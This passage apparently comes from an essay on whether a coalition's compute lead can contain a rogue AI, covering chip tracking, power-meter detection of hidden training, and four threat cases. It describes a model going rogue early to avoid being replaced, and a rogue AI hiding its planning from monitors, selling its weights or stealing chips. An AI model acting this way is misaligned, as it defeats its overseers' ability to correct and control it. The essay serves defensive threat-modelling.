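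There are ways to find chips without satellites, but they have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners outside China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that inspectors could reliably detect secret data centres, particularly if someone spread a cluster over several sites, and recommends tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards.

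Monitoring can also force secret training to use more compute. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a power meter outside the operator's control would catch most hidden runs. In small-scale tests, evading detection took 93% to 267% more compute. With that overhead, a 100 to 1 advantage in raw compute would become an advantage of between 193 to 1 and 367 to 1 in useful training compute.

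This matters much less if the rogue AI starts from a copied frontier model. Even if fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 FLOP took 1% of the original compute, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do it in about three days.

### Four cases

The value of a hundredfold lead depends mainly on where the rogue AI's model came from and on what it is trying to do.

| | The rogue AI wants to outcompete the coalition | The rogue AI wants to cause one great harm |
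|---|---|---|
| It trained its own small model | A better model, more copies and about 2.6 years' lead | Protection if its model isn't yet good enough, and otherwise only help with defence |
| It copied a frontier model | More copies and faster research, but no better model at first | Help with finding flaws and detecting the attack |

The coalition is safest when the rogue AI has trained its own model and has to outcompete everyone else. If the rogue AI trained its model with 10^24 FLOP and the coalition used 10^26, the coalition's model would be about 18 index points ahead and could probably complete tasks about eight times as long. The rogue AI has to expand to win, and expansion makes it easier to find. Even if its compute doubled every year relative to the coalition's, it would need 6.6 years to catch up. The coalition would lose only if it wasted its lead, for example by letting the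 rogue AI steal a better model.

If the same rogue AI's only goal is to cause one great harm, the coalition's lead matters less than how much compute the harm requires. If the harm requires ten times the rogue AI's training compute, the coalition has about 15 months to prepare, assuming the rogue AI has access to methods that improve sixfold a year. If the rogue AI's model is already good enough, the coalition's better model can only help stop the attempt or limit the damage.

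A rogue AI might act too early. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* quotes Toby Ord's argument that a model expecting its developer to replace it within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning. An early attempt by a weak model would be more likely to fail and would give the coalition a warning.

A rogue AI that has a copied frontier model and wants to outcompete the coalition is a more even match at first. Its model is as good as the coalition's, and possibly better if the coalition can no longer trust its own copies. But the coalition can run a hundred times as many copies and do far more research, so its position should improve with every new model it trains. This gives the rogue AI good reason to move quickly, by selling its weights, recruiting people or stealing more chips. In this case the hundredfold advantage helps a great deal if the coalition's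 AIs are loyal, but it takes a year or more to produce a large gap in ability.

The coalition gets the least from its compute lead when the rogue AI has a copied frontier model and wants to cause one great harm. Training a better model doesn't make the copy less capable, and the attack may come before that training is finished. The coalition can use its extra chips to search its systems for flaws and watch for signs of an attack. Barak argues that detection favours the defender, because an attacker has to avoid it every time. If an attack takes ten steps that outsiders could notice, and the coalition has an independent 30% chance of noticing each one, the attack goes unnoticed only about 3% of the time. But a rogue AI can do much of its planning on its own servers, where the coalition can't see it, so there may be only one or two steps to notice. With two steps, the attack goes unnoticed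 about half the time.
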